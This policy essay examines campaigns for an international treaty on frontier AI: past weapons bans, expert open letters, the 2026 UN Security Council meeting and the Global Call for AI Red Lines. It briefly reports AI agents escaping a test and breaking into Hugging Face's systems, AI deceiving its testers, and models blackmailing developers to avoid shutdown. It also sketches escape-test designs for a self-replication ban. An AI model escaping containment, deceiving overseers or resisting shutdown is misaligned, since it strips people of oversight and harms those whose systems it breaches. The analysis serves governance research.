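A campaign has no vote on a treaty, so it needs the six capacities to influence each stage. To get a problem onto the agenda, it needs evidence that officials will repeat in their own name. One shared demand stops governments from satisfying the most moderate members and ignoring the rest. National member groups can press their own ministries for years, which a single office in Geneva can't do in a hundred capitals. During the drafting, campaigners need access to delegates and wording to give them. Afterwards, they need people to monitor whether parties follow the rules.

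The two outside conditions concern the powers to convene negotiations and to set their rules, which only states have. Each condition needs a sign that an observer could have checked at the time, so that a campaign isn't credited with a capacity just because it won.

| Needed | Observable sign | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared demand | Member groups all ask for the same thing | Total ban throughout | Simple ban, after an earlier plan for full disarmament | Total ban at first, later a mix of bans and rules |
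| Joint organisation across countries | National groups lobby their own ministries | 1,400 groups in about 90 countries | Several hundred partners in over 100 countries | About 270 groups in some 70 countries |
| Evidence governments accept | Officials use it in their own statements | Strong | Strong, though nuclear powers reject the conclusion | Disputed, with few known victims until recently |
| Access to delegations | Campaigners can speak and see drafts | Strong | Strong, apart from closed sessions | Limited at times by Russia's objections |
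| Treaty text ready to table | Campaign wording enters official drafts | Yes, on the definition of a mine | Yes, on help for victims | Partly, but without the prohibitions |
| Monitoring after signature | A regular report covers all states | Yes | Yes | Tracks states' positions, with no treaty to monitor |
| Willing lead states | A government proposes negotiations with a date | Canada | Austria and five others | Seven states, only inside the CCW |
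| Forum without a veto | The rules allow a vote on the text | Yes | Yes | No |

Stop Killer Robots has weaker evidence and a less clear demand than its predecessors, but the larger difference is in outside conditions. Some of the delay was bad luck. Its supporters stayed in the CCW for two review cycles, while the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left after one failure. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* lists the pandemic, which forced diplomats into online and hybrid meetings, among the reasons they stayed.

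A handful of cases is too few to show how much each item matters, and the ban on blinding lasers doesn't fit the pattern. States adopted it by consensus within the CCW in 1995, without a mass campaign. The Red Cross had persuaded governments mainly through four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and the United States turned from an opponent into a leading supporter. So a forum without a veto is necessary only when some state would use the veto, as at least one of the leading powers probably would on frontier AI.

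### Would the method work on frontier AI?

Recruitment is harder for AI campaigners because a loss of control over AI has not happened, so they have no equivalent of the people who had lost legs whom landmine campaigners could introduce to delegates. But earlier treaties have dealt with future harm. The laser ban protected soldiers from an injury that hardly any had suffered, and supporters of the nuclear ban relied partly on models of famine after a nuclear war. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though nobody could point to particular patients whose cancer those chemicals had caused.

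In all these cases, however, experts largely agreed on how the harm would occur. A laser burns the retina, and chlorine destroys ozone. Experts still disagree about whether advanced AI systems would resist human control and how likely this is to end in disaster. That disagreement is probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of victims.

AI incidents can give officials some real events to examine instead of predictions, such as a system deceiving its testers or breaking into a computer network without instructions to do so. But the incidents with the most victims, such as fraud and faked sexual images, mainly support rules on how people use AI, which would belong in a different treaty. A developer can also say it has fixed the fault. And the company usually holds the records, whereas doctors and deminers collected their own evidence about mines. Incidents would persuade more governments if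 companies had to report them and outsiders could check the reports. Campaigners might therefore do well to ask for mandatory reporting and outside checks first, even though these demands are less likely to excite the public.

The second difficulty is that frontier AI is general-purpose and useful. The same model may help a hospital, a bank and an army, so few governments would accept a total ban. A campaign that asked for one could later have to revise its demand, as Stop Killer Robots did. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which forbids the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but lets industry make many of the same substances for peaceful purposes. Inspectors visit factories to check compliance.

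The Chemical Weapons Convention is only a partial precedent for AI. A chemical plant is used to break the rules when someone wants a weapon, but an AI developer could cause a disaster while trying to build a good research assistant. A treaty that banned only bad purposes would not cover this, so an AI treaty would have to limit what systems can do, or require tests before developers train or release them. Governments also negotiated the convention for years in a forum that worked by consensus, with support from the United States and the Soviet Union, rather than through the campaign method.

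Only a few companies can build frontier models, which makes rules easier to apply because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. Training the largest models also takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The ozone treaty benefited from a similar concentration, since a small number of chemical companies made most of the banned substances and could develop replacements. The advantage may be temporary for AI, because as methods improve, more developers can reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, and once a company publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can run it.

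The concentration is also a political problem. Mine producers were spread over many countries, so the ban could go ahead without the United States. The leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese. If 120 other governments banned a dangerous kind of training, they might be banning something that hardly anyone in their countries could do. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, AI has few critical states, and the campaign method works best when a coalition can do without some of them.

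Supporters of a humanitarian ban would answer that stigma can influence governments that haven't joined it. With AI, stigma would probably restrain buyers and users before developers. A bank may avoid a product that embarrasses its customers, much as the Dutch pension fund ABP stopped investing in makers of nuclear weapons. But AI developers have many customers who like the product, and it would be hard to make people ashamed of a system they use for homework or bookkeeping.

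Stigma might work better with narrow red lines than with a general campaign against frontier AI. The red lines could rule out particular practices, such as releasing a powerful model that no outsider has tested, or letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Developers would have less reason to defend such a practice, and they depend on skilled employees who can leave if they disapprove of it. But a successful campaign for narrow red lines could leave most of the race between companies untouched.

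An AI treaty may also come too late. The landmine campaign took about five years from its founding to the treaty's signing, and the nuclear campaign took ten years to get a treaty adopted. Frontier models change within months, so a limit that negotiators design for one generation of models may be useless by the time parliaments approve it.

The delay is partly a choice. Once Canada and Norway had committed, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions each took little more than a year to negotiate. States can also write general duties into the treaty and let a technical body revise the thresholds, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its controls without negotiating a new treaty. The body would need the power to decide by vote, because otherwise one government could block updates to the rules as the technology changed.

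### Starting without the leading powers

Because of these difficulties, some people would rather see campaigners press for national laws and an agreement between the United States and China than for a worldwide treaty. Such an agreement would cover most of the important AI developers. A treaty without the two countries could take up diplomats' limited time and let governments claim progress while the companies carried on as before. The nuclear ban has not affected arsenals, which gives this criticism some force.

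The direct route has problems too. Independent organisations can lobby in the United States but have little room to do so in China, so a campaign would put most of its pressure on the United States. American officials could object that it was asking them to slow down alone. Other governments would also have no say in a bargain about risks that their citizens share. They could still draft a text, work out how to check compliance and make it more awkward for the two powers to refuse. This would support a later agreement between the powers but would not replace it.

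A coalition of other states would be stronger if it could restrict trade as well as express disapproval. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a practical reason to join by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with those that stayed outside. AI developers want foreign customers, and the most advanced chips depend on suppliers outside the United States and China. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits on these chips, and factories in Taiwan produce many of them. If governments made access to their markets or equipment conditional on safety rules, they could affect companies whose own governments had not joined.

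Leading a campaign for an AI treaty would be a considerable risk for the Netherlands or Taiwan, because both depend on the United States for much of their security. Taiwan is also not a UN member and could not easily join a treaty. Canada and Norway led campaigns against weapons that their armed forces could give up without losing much. A state that led on AI might have to risk trade, investment and an ally's goodwill, and its companies might lose access to the best models.

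## What have expert statements on AI risk achieved?

People who want limits on frontier AI have no injured survivors to bring before delegates, so they have relied mostly on well-known scientists, who have signed several public warnings since March 2023. The warnings helped bring the subject before heads of government and the UN Security Council. But no government has ordered the pause called for in the first warning, or the ban on superintelligence called for in another in 2025.

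### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns but not its more alarmist claims, and asked for a world summit on AI.

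The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much shorter text on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later Britain announced a summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park in November. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

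The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings of Western and Chinese scientists, run by a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum. Participants issued consensus statements near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Each statement has a few dozen signatories at most, but they include Bengio and the Chinese scientist Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Beijing statement, the most specific, proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its developers about what it can do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines later took up the same idea. Some Chinese participants advise their government, so officials in Beijing probably know about the statements, but it is hard to trace any decision to them.

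In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute had counted 134,015 signatures by June 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signers as different as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety considers the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

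The US government has moved the other way. In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and a citizens' petition, Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, asks senators to co-sponsor it. The bill's name matches the statement's demand, but that doesn't prove the statement prompted the bill.

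### Did the statements cause what followed?

The British government was already interested in AI risk before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so the British summit is weak evidence of the statement's influence. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before the statement, and Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models in April 2023. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies, and the joint statement they issued mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement may have had the smaller effect of making a summit easier to defend in public.

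Officials' own statements are better evidence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament and then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, which the statement had not mentioned. Two years later South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, invoked Hinton's words in the Security Council, according to a United Nations record of the meeting. Officials who repeat a warning in their own name have accepted it as evidence, at least in that speech, but they have not necessarily accepted the signers' remedy.

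Opinion surveys can't separate the letters' effect from that of other events. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Both letters appeared in that period, but millions of people also first used a chatbot then. In a later American poll, released with the superintelligence statement, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until it was provably safe, and only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo (Fortune, 2025). Respondents answered before the statement could have influenced them. Politicians can still learn from such a poll that limits on AI would be popular, although the organisation that paid for it wanted that result.

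AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Leaders had many reasons to mention it by then, including jobs, war and a summer of security incidents.

### Forecasts, records and incidents

Officials who can't judge a technical claim may accept it because of who makes it, so experts' authority is useful to a campaign. Hinton and Bengio can get an interview or a meeting with a minister that a new organisation might wait years for, and signing a letter takes them little effort.

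But other experts can cancel the effect by disagreeing, because a government that doesn't want to act can cite them instead. In October 2026 some 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign, and attributed the recent incidents to engineering failures rather than an existential danger. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, answered that the EU's AI Act was already sufficient, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

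The surgeons who treated mine victims were in a stronger position than experts warning about AI, because their records described injuries that had already happened and other doctors could examine the same patients. Doctors' studies of famine after a nuclear war were forecasts, like the warnings about AI. But everyone knew that nuclear weapons existed and what they did to a city, so the dispute was mainly about the smoke and its effect on harvests.

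Forecasts about AI depend on systems that nobody has built yet. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI able to automate AI research could compress years of progress into months. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researchers drew on figures from Anthropic, which reported that AI did 1 per cent of its research and development with only light supervision in March and 26 per cent in August. Tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The figures are useful, but they come from a company's own records, and the link between faster research and a loss of control still rests on argument.

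The incidents of 2026 are closer to the surgeons' evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days. Because Hugging Face kept that record, governments didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models, which three years of letters had not achieved. Still, an escape during a test can't show whether a future system could escape permanently.

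### Official panels

Governments now have two official alternatives to open letters. The Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. In it, around a hundred experts, some nominated by about thirty governments, summarise the research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

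Shared evidence matters in a negotiation because delegates who distrust one another, or the companies, can cite the same document. The UN panel described the Hugging Face break-in in a brief just as the 2026 General Assembly opened, and a small country's diplomat could cite that brief without having to defend a campaigner's version. The Red Cross supplied similar evidence in the landmine talks.

But neither body can press for a treaty. Governments decided what the panels would study and asked for assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. A divided group of scientists would also find it harder to agree on a report that recommended a ban, and governments that opposed the ban would stop trusting the authors. The panels have no national member groups to visit ministries after publication. The climate panel has the same limits, and governments have sometimes accepted its findings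 for years before acting on them.

Bengio's roles make it harder to distinguish neutral advice from campaigning. He is co-chair of the UN panel, leads the International AI Safety Report and signs campaigners' letters. When he briefed the Security Council in September, he also called for licences for frontier AI. A government that dislikes licensing could use this to question the panel's neutrality, even though the panel's findings don't depend on his opinion. The landmine campaign avoided this problem by leaving public criticism of governments to the ICBL and neutral advice to the Red Cross.

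### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency, brought Bengio before the Council along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. It was the Council's first formal meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The Council had held formal meetings on AI since July 2023, when Britain convened the first, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

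Altman told the ambassadors that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with them: "We cannot ignore them because they are right." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation.

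The other three permanent members were less encouraging. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it "with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its technology and warned against cliques. Russia's representative accepted the need for human control but thought each state should decide on its own controls and that dialogue should be based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Any of the three could veto a Council resolution, so campaigners can get publicity from the Council but are unlikely to get binding rules.

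The witnesses also made different proposals, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. Amodei wanted narrow, verifiable agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Delangue objected to frightening stories about AI and argued for open-source tools, which would spread the technology more widely. All four witnesses wanted better reporting of AI incidents.

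In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls that week for pacing and coordination but found them insufficient, arguing that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026).

### When developers sign the warning

AI companies that warn about AI attract suspicion because they can benefit from the warnings. Saying that a product might endanger humanity implies that it is very powerful. Licences and compulsory tests may cost a small rival more than a large company. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he set up his own AI company, and a six-month halt by the leading companies would have helped him catch up.

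Company leaders also lobby for particular rules. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly called in private for a US-led coalition. According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), Amodei's proposals included chip trade restrictions that would exclude China. He may sincerely believe these restrictions would make the world safer, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A Chinese diplomat could hardly ignore that when Amodei appeared at the Security Council three months later.

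Defenders of the companies' testimony reply that it goes against the companies' own interests. Warnings of extinction invite regulation, frighten customers and could be used in a lawsuit, so a company would not make them lightly. For the same reason, courts give extra weight to admissions that harm the person making them. Bengio gave the Council a better answer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He said he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

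Signing a statement goes against the signer's interest to the extent that the signer would lose something if it were carried out. The extinction statement required nothing of the companies whose leaders signed it. The superintelligence statement would have stopped work that several of those companies openly pursue, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta were not among its early signers, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*.

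Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. The statement explains that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Bengio rejected this argument at the Council: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that any single company could slow down, but one that stopped alone might lose its customers to the others.

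Employees who resign give up more than those who only sign a statement. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) urged others to leave too.

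Former employees of AI companies can describe decisions that outsiders never see, and they have less reason to flatter the company. Some may have grievances, and all of them lose access to new evidence when they leave. Their warnings reach the public. The woman who wrote the petition for Sanders's bill said on 10 September that she was "horrified" to read Anthropic researchers' warnings about extinction. The petition had only 645 of the 1,000 signatures it was then seeking, so it is better evidence that a warning can prompt action than that a movement exists.

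### Many signatures, several demands

Many of the same scientists signed several of these texts, but what they requested kept changing:

| Text | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories, then governments | Stop training more powerful models for six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Governments and developers | Forbid certain AI behaviours and uses |
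| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | US government | Develop ways to slow progress if necessary |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Governments and organisations that test AI | Containment standards, a global body and an incident register |

The requests in these statements are mostly compatible, and the newest are more practical than the first. But a foreign minister who wanted to help would still have to ask which one to propose. Landmine campaigners made the same demand for five years and counted the governments that agreed. The organisers of AI statements have mostly counted individuals, whose signatures don't commit governments to anything.

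Incident reporting comes closest to being a common request. All four witnesses at the Security Council wanted it. It also suits governments that are unsure about the larger danger, since they would learn more whichever side was right. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the time of the meeting.

Better evidence from such reports may have limited influence on Washington, though. Kratsios told the Council that the scientists' worries did not justify new global rules, without claiming that the incidents were invented or the scientists incompetent. To change that position, campaigns would need governments willing to impose consequences for refusal. Of these statements, only the employees' appeal asked a particular government to do this, and it was addressed to the United States itself.

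## What did the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask for, and what came of it?

Unlike most earlier statements on AI, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had a deadline for governments and staff to follow it up. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's eightieth-anniversary meeting. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that states would prohibit outright. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

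### What the signatories asked for

The Call is four short paragraphs long. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, large-scale manipulation and a loss of human control, and asks for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most of the former heads of state and organisations they wanted as signatories. Early signatories also told them that officials found a loss of control easier to grasp.

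The Global Call for AI Red Lines is less clear about what kind of agreement it seeks. The English text asks for "an international agreement", while the French asks for an "accord politique international", an international political agreement. Leaders can adopt a political agreement at a summit, but it isn't legally binding. A treaty with enforcement has to be negotiated and ratified, and fifteen months is very little time for both. The organisers themselves hoped for something more modest by the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers launching them.

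Three organisations ran the launch: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI policy; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty partner organisations helped. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch. Others could apply to sign through a form, and the organisers checked each name. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, now shows more than 300 people and 90 organisations, so most of the support came at the start.

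The signatories include former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, as well as senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed. Their signatures don't commit the Chinese government, but they make the Call harder to dismiss as a Western project. Human Rights Watch, ICAN and Stop Killer Robots, which have the most experience of turning such a demand into a treaty, are not among the signatories.

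### Ten examples and no list

The organisers offer ten examples of possible red lines. Six concern uses of AI, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance, or generating images of child sexual abuse. The other four concern the systems themselves, such as AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction or that nobody can shut down immediately. The organisers don't endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

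This openness makes the Call easier to sign. A government worried about children and another worried about biological weapons can support the same text, and each can expect a say in how it is interpreted. Supporters of the nuclear ban recruited governments in a similar way with the Humanitarian Pledge. If the Call had included a fixed list, some of its signatories from AI companies or from China would probably not have signed.

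However, states can't negotiate a ban without knowing what it covers. The Humanitarian Pledge was vague about the legal instrument, but it clearly concerned nuclear weapons. A diplomat who asks for instructions on "red lines" will have to say which ones, and some of the ten examples would be much harder to agree on than others. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but in the separate talks already under way on autonomous weapons, Russia blocked the word "negotiate" in November.

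A government can also act on only the easiest example in the Call and claim to have answered it. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The promise is worthwhile, but it would do nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control.

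The organisers then tried to narrow the subject, holding six workshops in five countries over six months, including one in London with 76 experts. They report that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is doubtful, since all six were among the organisers' own examples, which many participants had probably read. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) calls red lines on two of the six, large-scale manipulation and children's safety, "a critical priority". Six subjects are still too many for one mandate. Leaving the subject open was sensible for collecting signatures, but the organisers needed to choose one or two lines before they asked governments to act.

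### From a slogan to a clause

The red line on self-replication, meaning an AI system copying itself, shows how much work is left. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists' 2024 Beijing statement, lists it first, together with self-improvement. The Call's version would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

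An inspector would struggle to apply that wording. AI systems that write software can often copy files and start programs on other computers, so "capable" might cover products already in use. "Significantly" has no measure, and a manager could authorise unlimited copying in advance. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends identifying what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area. It treats self-replication as one of the easier cases because copying involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" would be harder to define, since a system may need more computing power just to finish its user's task.

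Leaving self-improvement aside, a clause on copying could have three parts. The figures here are only illustrations:

- Definition: a system replicates itself when its own actions start a working copy on a computer where its operator has not approved one. Backups don't count, and neither do extra copies that the operator starts to serve more users.
- Threshold: a developer may not release the system, or give it internet access inside the company, unless it replicates in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts under test conditions.
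- Test: an independent laboratory runs the system in a sealed network that imitates the internet. Testers order it to copy itself, give it tasks that copying would make easier, and try to trick it past its safeguards. The system fails a trial if a copy keeps running after they switch off the original.

The threshold is hard to prove by testing. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. But if users and attackers gave the system a million opportunities to escape, that rate would allow about 1,000 escapes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

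Even that would not be enough, because attackers search for the one input that works, according to commentary on the OECD site. A practical clause would also have to require that the model files be stored where the system cannot reach them, which inspectors could check directly.

Under the commentary's proposal, developers would have to prove compliance before release, as operators of nuclear plants must. The commentary acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably could not do so. A strict clause might therefore take popular products off the market, but a lenient one might permit the accident it was meant to prevent. Governments would have to decide how much risk to accept, and they are likely to disagree more about that than about the general idea of red lines.

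### The planned route

The organisers planned several steps towards their deadline. A coalition of willing countries would raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), while the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on which lines were clear and verifiable. States would endorse a first set at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would work out a fuller set in Geneva in July. The General Assembly resolution or the ministers' statement would follow. At the launch, Transformer predicted "an uphill battle turning words into action" in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

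The summit in India produced discussion of safety but no red lines. In one session, reported in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, speakers proposed incident reporting, open-source safety tools and an international centre for responding to incidents, and stressed the role of middle powers. The Call's organisers held a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but their account of the year mentions no red line that states endorsed there. In *Drawing the Line* (2026), Global Partners Digital recalls warning after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void".

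The Geneva meeting on 6–7 July was much larger, with more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In his opening speech, Guterres complained of an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). IISD reports that he named red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency.

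In the written consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computers, data and skilled people) first. Most other groups put safety first. The two ambassadors who chaired the meeting published a summary of the discussion, which is far weaker than an agreed set of prohibitions. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence", and the first two are AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries. These priorities reflect a difference in interests. A government whose citizens can barely use advanced AI has little reason to use its influence to limit it, unless the limits come with access or money.

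The scientific panel did not provide the brief the organisers had hoped for either. It had looked promising because its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Ressa, had both signed the Call, and Ressa had announced it. But they declined to make policy recommendations in the panel's first report because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The panel then planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

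Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Geneva discussions on safety, wanted more. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they called for independent tests against agreed thresholds before companies release new systems, and for a formal channel between the scientific panel and the diplomats. A serving minister's support for thresholds is useful to the organisers, but the article did not propose a negotiating mandate.

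### No government as sponsor

During the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, Donald Trump promoted "Super Intelligence" while other leaders asked for stronger safeguards, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In an initiative led by Norway and Finland, more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control. But there is no public record of a government submitting the resolution the organisers wanted, or of ministers launching negotiations on red lines.

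No government has formally sponsored the Call. Its website has sign-up options for individuals and organisations but none for states. Some signatories hold public office, including members of the European Parliament and an adviser to Nigeria's education minister, but they can't commit their governments. The organisers say they have worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries. These contacts could lead to sponsorship, but diplomats can attend a workshop without instructions from their governments.

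The organisers tend to read official reactions generously. After the launch, Segerie, the head of CeSIA and one of the Call's two lead organisers, noted that the United States had rejected "centralized global governance" but not every international norm. Trump had just offered to build an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. Segerie's reading was fair in 2025, but Trump's position had hardened by September 2026.

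The website's account of progress since the launch also lists Pope Francis and US Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. But Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance's administration opposes new global structures to constrain AI.

### The UN human rights chief

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was the most prominent official to adopt the phrase. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that countries hosting AI, and those in its supply chains, should "come together around agreed red lines", according to UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*. He also asked for independent verification.

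Türk came closer than the Call to saying where a line might be. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. A regulator could build a test for escape, since an escape leaves records. Findings of blackmail would depend more on how the test was designed, because developers have mostly seen blackmail in scenarios they invented.

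A week later Türk published an open letter, described in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wanted governments to make companies report serious incidents, verify what their systems can do and check their effects on human rights. He thought the United States and China in particular should align their rules to prevent a race to the bottom.

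Türk's proposal includes supply chains, so it would bring in the Netherlands and Taiwan, which have some influence even if the United States and China refuse to join. But Türk can't convene treaty negotiations or vote in them, and he doesn't control a market or chip production that he could use as leverage.

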